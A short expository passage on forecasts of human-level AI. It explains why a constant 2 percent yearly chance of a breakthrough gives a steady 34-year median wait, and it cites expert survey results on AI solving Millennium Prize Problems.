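Even if the forecast wait had stayed the same from one poll to the next, the earlier experts would not necessarily have been careless. Suppose the breakthrough that leads to human-level AI has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, regardless of what came before. The chance that it has not happened after *n* years is 0.98 to the power *n*, which falls to one half after about 34 years. Someone who believes this in 1972 should expect a median wait of 34 years and, if nothing has happened by 2006, another 34. This is reasonable for people who think they are waiting for an unpredictable insight, but less so once they can see steady progress.

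Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize Problem, as an example of a problem that needs such an insight, and noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve a major problem. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81 percent or more, and another quarter gave 30 percent or less. OpenAI's solution to Navier–Stokes, another of the prize problems, came in 2026.
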